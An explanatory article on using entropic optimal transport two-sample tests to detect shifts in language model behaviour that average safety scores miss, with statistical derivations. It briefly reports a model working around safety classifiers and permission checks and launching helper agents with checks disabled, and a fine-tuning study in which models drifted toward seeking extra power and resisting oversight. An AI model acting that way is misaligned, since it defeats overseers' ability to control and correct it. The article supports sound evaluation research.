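# Can entropic optimal transport two-sample tests detect changes in model behaviour that average safety scores miss?

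## Average safety scores, output distributions and two-sample tests

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. After its main training, developers usually give it safety training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests while still answering ordinary ones. To check the result, they send the model a set of test prompts and have a person or another model grade each response. They then report figures such as the refusal rate, which is the share of responses judged to be refusals, and the harm rate, which is the share judged harmful.

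Companies prominently report shares of this kind in the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts on which the response did not facilitate the harm, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions a product puts before the user's words), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" as its primary metric on difficult prompts.

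Neither figure describes the responses themselves. In discussing the lower score, Anthropic notes that when responses were framed as reducing harm, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. A percentage could not convey this pattern. Anthropic also had policy experts read transcripts in each area. Reading finds things that a rate misses, but it is slow and has no known error rate. A statistical test on the full set of responses might detect some of the same range of patterns, with a stated risk of being wrong.

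### From responses to a single number

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different responses. A model's output distribution gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt, or to a stated set of prompts, under fixed sampling settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which tests whether companies that host openly available models serve the models they advertise, defines the distribution formally. In its notation, π(x) is the probability of drawing prompt x from a chosen set, and P(y | x) is the probability that the model returns response y to that prompt. The pair therefore occurs with probability π(x)P(y | x), and these joint probabilities make up the distribution under test. Changing the set of prompts, the length limit or the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) changes this distribution,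 even if the model is unchanged.

An auditor can only sample from such a distribution, because it has too many possible responses to write out. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which are words and fragments of words, so a 250-token response has about 10¹²⁷⁷ possible forms.

An average safety score squeezes this distribution in two steps. The grader turns each response into a score s(x, y), say 1 for harmful and 0 for anything else. Averaging then gives the harm rate:

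harm rate = Σ π(x) P(y | x) s(x, y), summed over all prompts and responses.

Grading reduces each response to a score. Averaging then discards how the scores are distributed, unless every score is 0 or 1, in which case the average determines the distribution. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses scores anywhere between 0 and 1, such as toxicity ratings, and compares their whole distribution between two models. This keeps the information that averaging would lose, but it cannot recover anything about the responses that the scores left out.

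Suppose a developer collects 100 responses to harmful prompts before a round of training and 100 after it, and the grader marks 10 as harmful each time. The ten from before training are mild, such as general remarks on how phishing emails work, while the ten from after training are severe, finished phishing emails that a criminal could send as they are. The harm rate is still 10%, even though the output distribution has changed in a way the developer would want to know about.

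A graded scale would detect this change. If harmless responses score 1, mild harm 2 and severe harm 5, the mean rises from 1.1 to 1.4. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) plots responses to harmful requests by a harmfulness score of this sort, before and after fine-tuning (further training on new examples). After one kind of fine-tuning, a small Llama model's responses were spread over scores 2 to 5, with a substantial group at 5. The mean rose there too, so the plot added detail about a change that was already visible in the average.

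Graded averages can also miss changes. For example, all ten harmful responses might score 3 before training, while five score 2 and five score 4 afterwards. The mean stays at 1.2 and the harm rate at 10%, even though half of the harmful responses have become worse. The developer can add another score, but only for a change that somebody has anticipated.

### The two-sample problem

*Two-Sample Homogeneity Test via Entropic Optimal Transport* (Ma, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) sets out the general version of the standard statistical problem underlying this question. Two independent samples are drawn from unknown distributions P and Q, one from each. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the alternative is that P ≠ Q. In a safety audit, P is the output distribution before training and Q is the one after it.

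A two-sample test computes a single number from both samples, the test statistic, with larger values indicating a larger difference. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below a level chosen beforehand, often 5%. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies this rule to language models accessed over the internet, concluding that two services are not identical when the p-value is small enough.

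The p-value depends on the choice of statistic, as the phishing example shows. The difference in harm rates is zero, and every possible absolute difference is at least that large, so the p-value is 1. Another statistic is the gap between the two models in the number of severe responses among the twenty harmful ones. If training had changed nothing, all 184,756 ways of dividing those twenty responses into two groups of ten would be equally likely. Only two of them completely separate the mild responses from the severe ones, so the p-value is about 1 in 92,000. (Permutation tests apply the same reshuffling idea to statistics too complicated to count by hand.) Both calculations use the same responses, but the second requires someone to have chosen severity as the thing to count. A general two-sample test is appealing because it might find the change without anyone choosing severity in advance.

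One way such a test can fail is by rejecting when the two distributions are equal. The probability of this is the false-alarm rate, or type I error rate. A calibrated test holds this rate at a chosen level. At 5%, an auditor who compared an unchanged model with itself twenty times should expect about one false alarm. Richter and colleagues checked their test on text generated from the same models with different random seeds, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

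A test can also miss a difference that exists. Its power is the probability that it rejects when a given difference is present, and a power figure means little without stating the difference and the number of responses. Gao and colleagues ran simulations of their best-performing test against models they had compressed, as a host might do to save money, or altered to carry a hidden watermark. The median power was 77.4% with an average of 10 responses per prompt. The test had much lower power against the mildest compression, a format called fp16, with the same number of responses.

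For this reason, a failure to reject does not show that nothing changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a study in which a model's misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, and asks how anyone would know whether the rise was real. With 1,000 responses from each version, an ordinary comparison of two proportions at the 5% level would detect a true change of that size less than a third of the time, so most auditors would report no significant difference even though the rate had more than doubled.

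Published safety documents sometimes rely on findings of no statistically significant difference. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to its predecessor on most categories of disallowed content, and the GPT-6 Astra card calls a drop in one image-safety score not statistically significant. Those phrases alone don't show how large a deterioration the evaluation could have missed. Kaplan proposes checking the method the way laboratories check a weighing scale, by comparing the model with itself to measure how much apparent change is noise and inducing drift of known strength to measure how much the method detects. Every finding of "no change" would then come with a bound on the change that could have gone undetected.

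### Why a test on text needs a distance

An auditor with one number per response can sort the numbers and compare the two sorted lists, but whole responses have no natural order. The simplest alternative is to count exact matches, but Gao and colleagues point out that a small sample may contain no duplicate responses. In that case, a hundred responses from the old model would have no matches among a hundred from the new one, but two batches from the old model would have no matches either, so the count couldn't show whether the model had changed. The test therefore needs a measure of distance that places two differently worded refusals close together and a refusal far from a finished phishing email.

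The usual way to measure the distance between responses is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate model computes each list, often several hundred numbers long, and is trained to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. The numbers serve as coordinates, so each response is a point in space and the distance between any two points is the ordinary one. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) treats a model as a random mapping from queries to responses. An embedding function turns each response into a vector, and the test compares the distributions of the vectors instead of the distributions of the texts.

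If two models have the same output distribution, their embedded outputs also have the same distribution, so a fixed embedding cannot create a difference between them, but it can hide one that exists. For example, an embedding might give a general remark about phishing and a usable phishing email nearly the same coordinates because both are about the same subject. If one model tended to write the remark and the other the email, their points would barely differ, and the test would have little power to detect a difference that matters for safety.

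*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) assumes that distances between embeddings match human judgements of similarity, up to a rescaling that preserves order. This is a strong assumption, because a mildly harmful output and a severely harmful one may differ only in a few operative details. The test that performed best for Gao and colleagues uses no embeddings and takes no account of meaning, since it only counts the positions at which two responses have the same token.

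### The question, and how close the evidence comes

Agarwal and Luedtke (2026), in *Sinkhorn Treatment Effects*, developed the test for causal inference. Researchers in that field usually summarise a treatment by its average effect, which Agarwal and Luedtke argue can mask effects away from the centre of the distribution. Their statistic estimates the Sinkhorn divergence, which is roughly how far one cloud of points must move to match another, adjusted so that identical clouds score zero. An aggregated version combines the results from several degrees of smoothing into one test.

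To help with safety training, the test must detect changes that leave the average safety score the same, like the one from mild to severe. It must also stay reliable on text, with a false-alarm rate near the chosen level and useful power at a number of responses that an auditor can realistically collect.

There is decent evidence that entropic optimal transport tests can, in principle, detect changes that an average misses. Agarwal and Luedtke prove, under stated conditions, that the probability of detecting any fixed difference approaches 1 as the sample grows. In one of their simulations, the two distributions had equal means and differed only in how the points were spread around them. Neither result shows how well the test works with a few hundred responses. Their evidence on reliability comes from simulated Gaussian data and from microscopy images reduced to ten numbers each. On the images,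 with 5,000 observations and a 5% significance level, the single-setting version of the test gave false alarms about 4% of the time. They did not try it on text. Ma and colleagues, whose test also uses entropic optimal transport but with a different statistic, tried theirs only on simulations and bicycle-hire records.

The evidence from language models comes from other tests. In the work closest in subject, Richter and colleagues removed the safety alignment from three models by fine-tuning and detected the change with hundreds of prompts. When they compared seven variants of Llama 3, however, mean toxicity moved in step with the distances between the distributions, so an average would have been enough to detect those differences. Gao and colleagues came closer to showing a change that an average misses. On a coding task, some pairs of model versions both scored below 10% but produced very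 different output. In one such pair, a hosted copy of Llama 3.1 returned wrong code and a compressed copy of the same model returned gibberish. Coding accuracy is not a safety score, but a safety pass rate is calculated in the same way.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a closer method, a two-sample test on embedded responses to detect changes in hosted models, but its statistic is the energy distance, which does not involve transport. *ENIGMA* (2025) computes a Sinkhorn divergence between a language model's internal states and those of a reference version, but uses it as a training penalty, so there is no null hypothesis or false-alarm rate to check. No published study appears to have run the aggregated Sinkhorn test on a language model's responses before and after safety training. For now, any conclusion about that use has to be inferred from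 proofs about the test and from experiments that used either different data or a different statistic.

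## Changes in behaviour that an average safety score does not show

An average safety score can stay the same while the severity of responses changes, as in the phishing example, but it can also miss other changes. Changes on different prompts can cancel out. A model can refuse in a new way without refusing more or less often, or its responses can become less varied. A few very harmful responses can appear among thousands of ordinary ones, and a score already close to 0% or 100% may have no room left to move. Recent experiments and developers' documents contain real cases of most of these, but few of the experiments directly compare the same model before and after safety training.

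### Opposite changes that cancel

Suppose an auditor sends a model 100 prompts about fraud and 100 about self-harm, and 10 responses in each group are harmful. After further training, 2 of the fraud responses and 18 of the self-harm responses are harmful. The overall harm rate is 10% both times, but the model has become more dangerous to people who are already at risk.

Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, showed a similar change on factual questions. Anthropic reports that it declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. The net score alone therefore does not show that users were getting more wrong answers.

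An average can also hide a large change in one category even when no other category offsets it. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% for that model, against 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Almost the whole gap came from prompts about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. The overall rate fell by only 1.4 points although the failure rate in that category was over 20 points higher. Anthropic likewise describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as similar to its earlier models in general, but with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic could see both problems because it had scored the categories separately.

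### Changes within one label

A model that answers 100 harmful prompts with 100 curt refusals has a refusal rate of 100%. If training turns 80 of those into refusals that explain the danger and suggest something safer, the rate is still 100%. The label "refusal" can include very different responses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a paper on how users react to refusals, distinguishes five kinds of response: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection to another topic, partial compliance and full compliance. In its user study, it counts the first four as refusals, including partial compliance, in which the model gives general information and never says that it is declining.

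The best controlled example is OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse harmful requests outright, and the other learned through "safe completion" training, which penalises a response according to how harmful it is and rewards any help that stays within the rules. The researchers drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, sampled four responses to each and had another model grade them.

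On openly malicious prompts the two versions were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version's safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, where a flat refusal earns 1 and a concrete, appropriate alternative earns 3. Its unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version, and the share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower. This is the reverse of the phishing example, because the worst responses improved much more than the overall share of safe responses. The two versions came from separate training runs, so strictly speaking this compares two kinds of safety training rather than one model before and after a change.

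The same researchers compared two released models on prompts about biological risks. Of the unsafe responses from o3, which had refusal training, 42.7% carried moderate or high potential harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The models differ in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer on the ordinary binary score, so an average would have shown an improvement, but not that the remaining failures were milder.

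Refusal style has changed greatly across generations of models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to label how each one refused. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 0–4%. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. These patterns are not sampling noise, because when the researchers collected new responses from 13 of the models, partly on new prompts, the frequency of each stylistic feature differed from the original by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

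The study does not hold the refusal rate fixed, though. The models complied, fully or in part, with between 8% and 38% of prompts, and they differ in far more than their safety training. The study therefore shows that refusals given the same label can differ greatly, but not that a particular round of safety training changed them.

Fine-tuning can make a model's harmfulness and compliance rates differ, although people often treat the two labels as interchangeable. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same models for both during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Compliance rates were generally higher, which means that the models often gave safe answers that were not refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) gave identical prompts to many fine-tuned models and found direct compliance, compliance that opens with a refusal, off-topic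 rambling, and failure to produce the requested format. Compliance that opens with a refusal is especially hard to grade, because a grader might count it as either compliance or refusal.

System cards sometimes describe such changes in words. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved in line with Opus 4.8 in longer conversations, but noted that its responses tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts.

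### Lost variety

A model's refusal rate can stay the same while its refusals become less varied. For example, a model might refuse the same prompt 16 times out of 16 both before and after training. Before training, four of the refusals are apologies, four are explanations of the law, four are offers of other help and four are expressions of concern. After training, all 16 are offers of other help.

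Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured losses like this in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They tested 13 versions on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct responses a set contains. In the example above, it would fall from 4 to 1 if the four kinds of response had nothing in common. In Olmo 3, the score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models. The average distance between embedded responses fell from 0.32 to 0.12 in one line of models and 0.11 in another.

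On most tasks, variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. In story writing, one finished model scored 0.80 for varied wording, up from 0.23 for the base model, even though its stories were much more alike in meaning. A judge model preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. An average quality score would therefore have shown a clear improvement, and a measure based on words would have shown an increase in variety instead of a decrease.

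It is uncertain how much of this loss of variety comes from safety training. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that researchers widely attribute it to training driven by safety objectives, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) lists several studies in which aligned models produced less varied text than their base versions. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) offers a mechanism. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of responses, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. The paper proves that when groups of people disagree, this method makes the majority's preference far more common in the model's output than it is among the people.

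This can happen even when the choices are not about safety. Karouzos and colleagues studied general post-training, and none of their tasks was a set of harmful requests. They found that the mix of training data affected when models lost variety. Models that learned from only two teacher models lost 62% of the base model's variety at the first stage, compared with 38% for models that learned from a broader mix. It is reasonable to expect safety training on uniform refusals to make refusals less varied too, but this experiment did not measure that.

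Less variety is not necessarily bad for safety. Suppose one model responds harmfully 10% of the time to each of 100 prompts, and another always responds harmfully to ten of the prompts and never to the other ninety. Both have a harm rate of 10%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries any of the prompts ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful response from the first model. With the second model, retrying never produces a harmful response on ninety of the prompts. An auditor would want to know which of the two models the training had produced.

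### Rare severe responses and scores near their limits

A single severely harmful response hardly affects an average. Say a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 100 are mildly harmful. After training, 99 are mildly harmful and one is severely harmful. The harm rate stays at 1%. On the earlier scale of 1, 2 and 5, the mean rises from 1.0100 to 1.0103, which is too small a change to notice.

Frequencies this low occur in practice. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with those checks disabled. They made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A two-sample test has no advantage here, because it also needs a sample large enough to contain such a response.

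Rates near 0% or 100% are common in system cards, particularly for over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests). Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives over-refusal rates of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Opus 4. The margins of error, 0.09 and 0.07 percentage points, are larger than the rates. Mythos Preview's over-refusal rate was 0.06%, according to *Section 8*. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on another Anthropic card, calls the test of harmful requests "saturated" because the model scored 99.78%.

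An over-refusal rate of 0.06% means about six refusals in 10,000 harmless requests. The other 9,994 responses could become vaguer, more preachy or more careless without changing the rate. Some scores do change, as Fable 5.1's lower harmless response rate showed.

### A drift that the overall score missed

Kaplan's study is the most detailed case of behaviour changing while the average stays steady. It examines deliberate damage to models rather than safety training. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share that contained subtly harmful advice from 0% to 100%. He compared each result with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice, to separate the effects of the harmful content from those of fine-tuning in general.

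A preliminary run tested seven traits with 282 questions. After fully harmful fine-tuning, the overall share of aligned answers fell by only 2.6 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, which is indistinguishable from noise. But the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points, and the score for accepting human oversight fell by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline. If the seven traits counted equally, the other five must have risen by about 3 points on average, too little for a run of that size to detect. The drift therefore probably did not show in the overall score mainly because five nearly steady traits diluted it.

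Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two traits that had changed. For self-interest, he wrote 30 questions, called stems, about whether the model would turn down resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs. Another model rewrote each stem in six ways, giving 180 questions. A classifier model labelled every reply, and only a clear refusal of the extra power counted as aligned. Because six versions of one question tend to get similar answers, Kaplan treated the stem as the independent unit and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole stems. He did the same for oversight, and added 35 single questions from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

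Each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice, so that each model could be compared with itself. On self-interest, the two sets of answers differed by 0.6 points on average and by about 3 points in a typical case. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance alone.

He also calculated the smallest drift that the questions would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. This equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many stems. For self-interest, the smallest detectable drift ranged from about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on to about 11 for Llama. For the harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23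 points.

The main results depended heavily on whether Qwen wrote out its reasoning before it answered. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, relative to the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning phase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
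| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful data, the same weights showed a drift of about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. A second judge, which graded replies from 1 to 7, also found little change with reasoning on (0.02 of a point), so the 1-point figure was not simply the product of a crude label. But 97% of the comparison model's replies already scored 7, which left the scale little room to show a change. On the trait closest to self-interest, however, readings of the model's internal state had moved 71% of the way to their position after fully harmful training.

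The per-trait averages showed the drift in self-interest without measuring the distance between responses. Kaplan needed well-chosen questions, separate scores and accurate error bars. For a developer who already worries about self-interest, per-trait averages are a better tool than a general two-sample test because they also show which trait changed and in which direction.

The results with reasoning on are discouraging for transport tests and every other method that looks only at final answers, because no statistic can recover a drift from the answers if reasoning keeps it out of them. Kaplan's scores do not prove that the two sets of answers had identical distributions, and a transport test might have rejected because of some difference in wording that neither scorer graded. But it would not have found the 30-point fall, which was absent from the text. Adding the written reasoning to the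 sample would probably not have helped much, since the reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers (94.8% of the time against 95.1%). Switching the reasoning off and asking again did reveal the drift. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift from 21 points to 5.

### Would more and better averages be enough?

Researchers found almost every change described so far by choosing a specific quantity and calculating it. Li and colleagues counted apologies, Yuan and colleagues graded severity, and Karouzos and colleagues estimated the number of distinct responses. An obvious conclusion is that developers should publish more averages and not use transport tests.

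If two models' output distributions differ, then in principle some score has a different average for each model. Some set of responses must be more probable under one model than under the other, so a score of 1 for responses in that set and 0 for all others would have different averages. The difficulty is finding such a score with a limited number of responses.

Developers can detect many of these changes by splitting the scores they already have by category. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) evaluated 213 publicly available fine-tuned models on 1,523 prompts in 13 categories, from violence to political persuasion. A judge graded each response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and the researchers compared each category's mean with that of the original model. Category means like these would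 have shown the changes in the fraud and self-harm example.

Testing each category separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor ran 13 independent tests at the 5% level on a model that had not changed, at least one would give a false alarm 49% of the time. Testing each category at about 0.4% would bring the overall rate back to roughly 5%, but would make every test less likely to detect a real change. Each test also has fewer prompts to work with. The violence category has 327 prompts but political persuasion has only 20, and with Kaplan's 35 harmful requests, a test could reliably detect only drifts of 11 points or more.

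Choosing the interesting averages after seeing the results creates a different problem, because the largest changes in a noisy set are partly luck. Kaplan avoided this by writing new questions for the two traits he had picked out. On those questions, self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18.

Each new score also needs a grader that can apply it. Li and colleagues developed their list of refusal features through three rounds of trial labelling. In a validation sample, two judge models agreed perfectly about apologies but only moderately about whether a refusal recommended a morally better course of action. Such disagreement makes a score noisy, so it can miss a real change as easily as a coarse score can.

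A more basic limit is that somebody has to think of the score. Yoshida and colleagues describe safety benchmarks as "incomplete by construction" when the concern is an unplanned side effect of training. In Kaplan's experiment, even fine-tuning on correct medical advice had such an effect. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 points, while its self-interest score did not get worse. A developer who tracked only self-interest would have approved the model. Because the cases in this literature are all ones that somebody thought to measure, they cannot show how often important changes go unscored. Sometimes the familiar averages are enough, as with Richter and colleagues' Llama variants.

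A test that needs no list of traits is therefore most useful alongside finer averages. It could flag a difference that no existing score captures in responses the auditor has already collected. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that a better scorer can be applied later, and a general test could give the auditor a reason to re-examine them. It would be less informative than a trait score, because a rejection might mean that the model has developed a dangerous new habit or merely that it has stopped apologising.

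Such a test would still depend on what the auditor chooses to collect. Kaplan notes that a change in a disposition cannot be detected if no question covers it, and this applies to a distance between distributions as much as to an average. An auditor who sent Qwen only harmful requests, with its reasoning on, could not use any test on the responses to find out how the model treats offers of extra power when its reasoning is off.

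## Entropic optimal transport and the Sinkhorn divergence

Embeddings give a distance between any two responses, but a two-sample test needs a distance between two distributions of responses. Optimal transport provides one by treating each distribution as material spread over the embedding space and measuring the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. Agarwal and Luedtke's test uses the Sinkhorn divergence, which is built from a smoothed version of this distance.

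A small example will serve for every step. Take the earlier case in which ten harmful responses all scored 3 for severity before training, while five scored 2 and five scored 4 afterwards. Suppose an embedding places these responses on a line according to their severity, with a score of 3 at the origin. The old distribution P then puts all its mass at 0, and the new distribution Q puts half at −1 and half at +1. Both have a mean of 0. (From here on, x and y stand for embedded responses.)

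### Moving one distribution onto another

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least work. He required all the sand at one place to go to a single destination. In *Statistical Optimal Transport*, Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) use the same P and Q to show that this version of the problem can have no solution, because all of P's mass is at 0 and half of it has to move in each direction. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich solved this by allowing the mass at a point to split.

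A transport plan that can split the mass at a point is called a coupling. For a finite number of responses, it is a table with a row for each point of P and a column for each point of Q, where the entry γ(x, y) is the mass moved from x to y. Each row must add up to P(x), the mass available at x, and each column must add up to Q(y), the mass required at y. A coupling is a joint distribution of old and new responses, but pairing two responses doesn't imply that the old one caused the new one or that both answered the same prompt.

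Agarwal and Luedtke set the cost of moving a unit of mass at half the squared distance, c(x, y) = ½‖x − y‖². The unregularised transport cost is the smallest total over all couplings:

OT₀(P, Q) = min over γ of Σ γ(x, y) c(x, y).

The example has only one possible coupling, which sends half the mass from 0 to −1 and half to +1. All the mass travels a distance of 1, at a cost of ½ per unit, so the total cost is ½. The mean stays the same because the moves to the left and right cancel. Transport costs cannot cancel, because a move has the same positive cost in either direction.

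Squaring the distance gives long moves more weight, so moving 1% of the mass by 10 units counts as much as moving all of it by 1 unit. In principle this suits an auditor who worries about a few extreme responses, provided that the sample contains some and the embedding places them far from the rest.

### The entropy term

The unregularised cost is slow to compute exactly. Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, say it takes on the order of n³ log n operations for samples of n points, or roughly 7 billion for 1,000 responses from each model, ignoring constant factors. The optimal coupling may also not be unique, and the cost can have kinks as the data vary. Both properties are awkward for a test statistic because Agarwal and Luedtke work out how theirs behaves by taking its derivatives.

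Entropic optimal transport adds a penalty that removes the kinks:

OT_ε(P, Q) = min over γ of [ Σ γ(x, y) c(x, y) + ε Σ γ(x, y) log( γ(x, y) / (P(x)Q(y)) ) ].

The new sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Here it compares the coupling with P(x)Q(y), the coupling in which a unit of mass has the same chances of each destination wherever it started. It is zero for that independent coupling and positive for every other. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, points out that it is also the mutual information between the starting point and the destination, so ε sets how heavily dependence between the two is penalised. Mass goes almost entirely to nearby destinations when ε is small and spreads out with little regard to distance when ε is large.

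The best coupling has a simple form, and a small rearrangement shows why. Pick two rows, x and x′, and two columns, y and y′. Add a tiny amount of mass at (x, y) and (x′, y′), and take the same amount away from (x, y′) and (x′, y). All the row and column totals stay the same. If the coupling is already the best one, neither this change nor its reverse can lower the objective, so the quantity

c(x, y) + ε log( γ(x, y) / (P(x)Q(y)) )

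must have the same sum over the two cells that gained mass as over the two that lost it. A table in which this holds for every choice of four cells is always a row term plus a column term, f(x) + g(y). Rearranging gives

γ(x, y) = P(x) Q(y) exp( (f(x) + g(y) − c(x, y)) / ε ).

Every entry of the transport plan is positive, so some mass moves between every pair of points, but the amount falls off exponentially with the transport cost. The terms f and g adjust the entries so that the rows and columns have the correct sums.

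### The Sinkhorn algorithm

This form turns a search over a whole table into a search for one number per row and one per column. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by repeated rescaling. It starts from the table K with entries exp(−c(x, y)/ε), multiplies each row by whatever factor gives it the right total, and then does the same for each column. Fixing the columns upsets the rows, so the algorithm returns to the rows and continues until both sets of totals are close enough. If a and b are the lists of required row and column totals, and u and v are the lists of factors, one round consists of

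u = a / (Kv), then v = b / (Kᵀu),

with division entry by entry.

For instance, let both distributions have points at −1 and +1, with weights of ½ and ½ in the old one and ¼ and ¾ in the new one, and let ε = 1. Moving between the points costs 2, so K has 1 on its diagonal and exp(−2), or 0.135, elsewhere. After one round the column totals are exact, but the row totals are 0.31 and 0.69 instead of the target 0.5 each. After two rounds the row totals are 0.41 and 0.59, and after six they are within 0.001 of the target. The finished coupling moves about 0.258 of the mass from −1 to +1 and 0.008 in the opposite direction. Without the entropy term, it would move exactly 0.25 from −1 to +1 and nothing back.

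Each round takes on the order of nm operations for samples of n and m responses, because the slowest step is multiplying by K. With 1,000 responses from each model, K has a million entries. Peyré shows that convergence slows as ε shrinks, so smaller values require more rounds. At moderate strengths, Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, found that 10 or 20 rounds were more than enough for points in a unit square with plain distance as the cost. Very small values of ε can also make entries of K round to zero. With a cost of 2 and ε = 0.001, for example, the entry is exp(−2000), which is too small for a computer's ordinary number format. Practical versions therefore work with logarithms throughout.

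Computing the divergence itself is unlikely to limit an audit. Feydy and colleagues computed it in seconds on a graphics processor for samples of 100,000 three-dimensional points each, and an audit would rarely collect that many responses. Embeddings with several hundred coordinates make each distance slower to calculate, but they don't change how the amount of computation grows with the number of responses.

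### Why a distribution has a cost to itself

The entropy term makes OT_ε(Q, Q) greater than zero unless Q has all its mass at one point. Without that term, comparing Q with itself would give zero, since all the mass can stay where it is. But a coupling that leaves everything in place makes the destination depend completely on the starting point, and the entropy term penalises that dependence.

For the Q of the main example, all the possible couplings can be written down. Let w be the share of the mass that stays put. The two diagonal entries are then w/2 each, and the other two are (1 − w)/2. Mass that crosses from one point to the other pays 2, so the moving cost is 2(1 − w). The independent coupling has ¼ in every cell, so the objective is

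2(1 − w) + ε [ w log(2w) + (1 − w) log(2(1 − w)) ].

Setting its derivative to zero gives log(w/(1 − w)) = 2/ε, or w = 1/(1 + exp(−2/ε)). Putting this value back into the objective gives

OT_ε(Q, Q) = −ε log( (1 + exp(−2/ε)) / 2 ).

At ε = 1, the best coupling of Q with itself keeps 88% of the mass in place, and the cost is 0.566. The cost from P to Q is ½ for every ε, because the only coupling between them is the independent one, which has zero entropy penalty. Q is therefore closer to P than to itself under the raw entropic cost.

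Feydy and colleagues call this the entropic bias. When they moved a cloud of points to minimise its raw entropic cost to a target, the cloud became a shrunken copy of the target. With squared-distance cost and unlimited ε, it would collapse to a single point at the target's mean, which is how P is related to Q. An auditor who used the raw cost could therefore judge a model whose varied answers had all collapsed into one average answer to be closer to the original than an unchanged model.

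The Sinkhorn divergence removes the bias by subtracting half of each distribution's cost to itself:

S_ε(P, Q) = OT_ε(P, Q) − ½ OT_ε(P, P) − ½ OT_ε(Q, Q).

If P = Q, the three terms cancel exactly. In the example, P has only one point and so costs nothing to itself, which leaves

S_ε(P, Q) = ½ + (ε/2) log( (1 + exp(−2/ε)) / 2 ).

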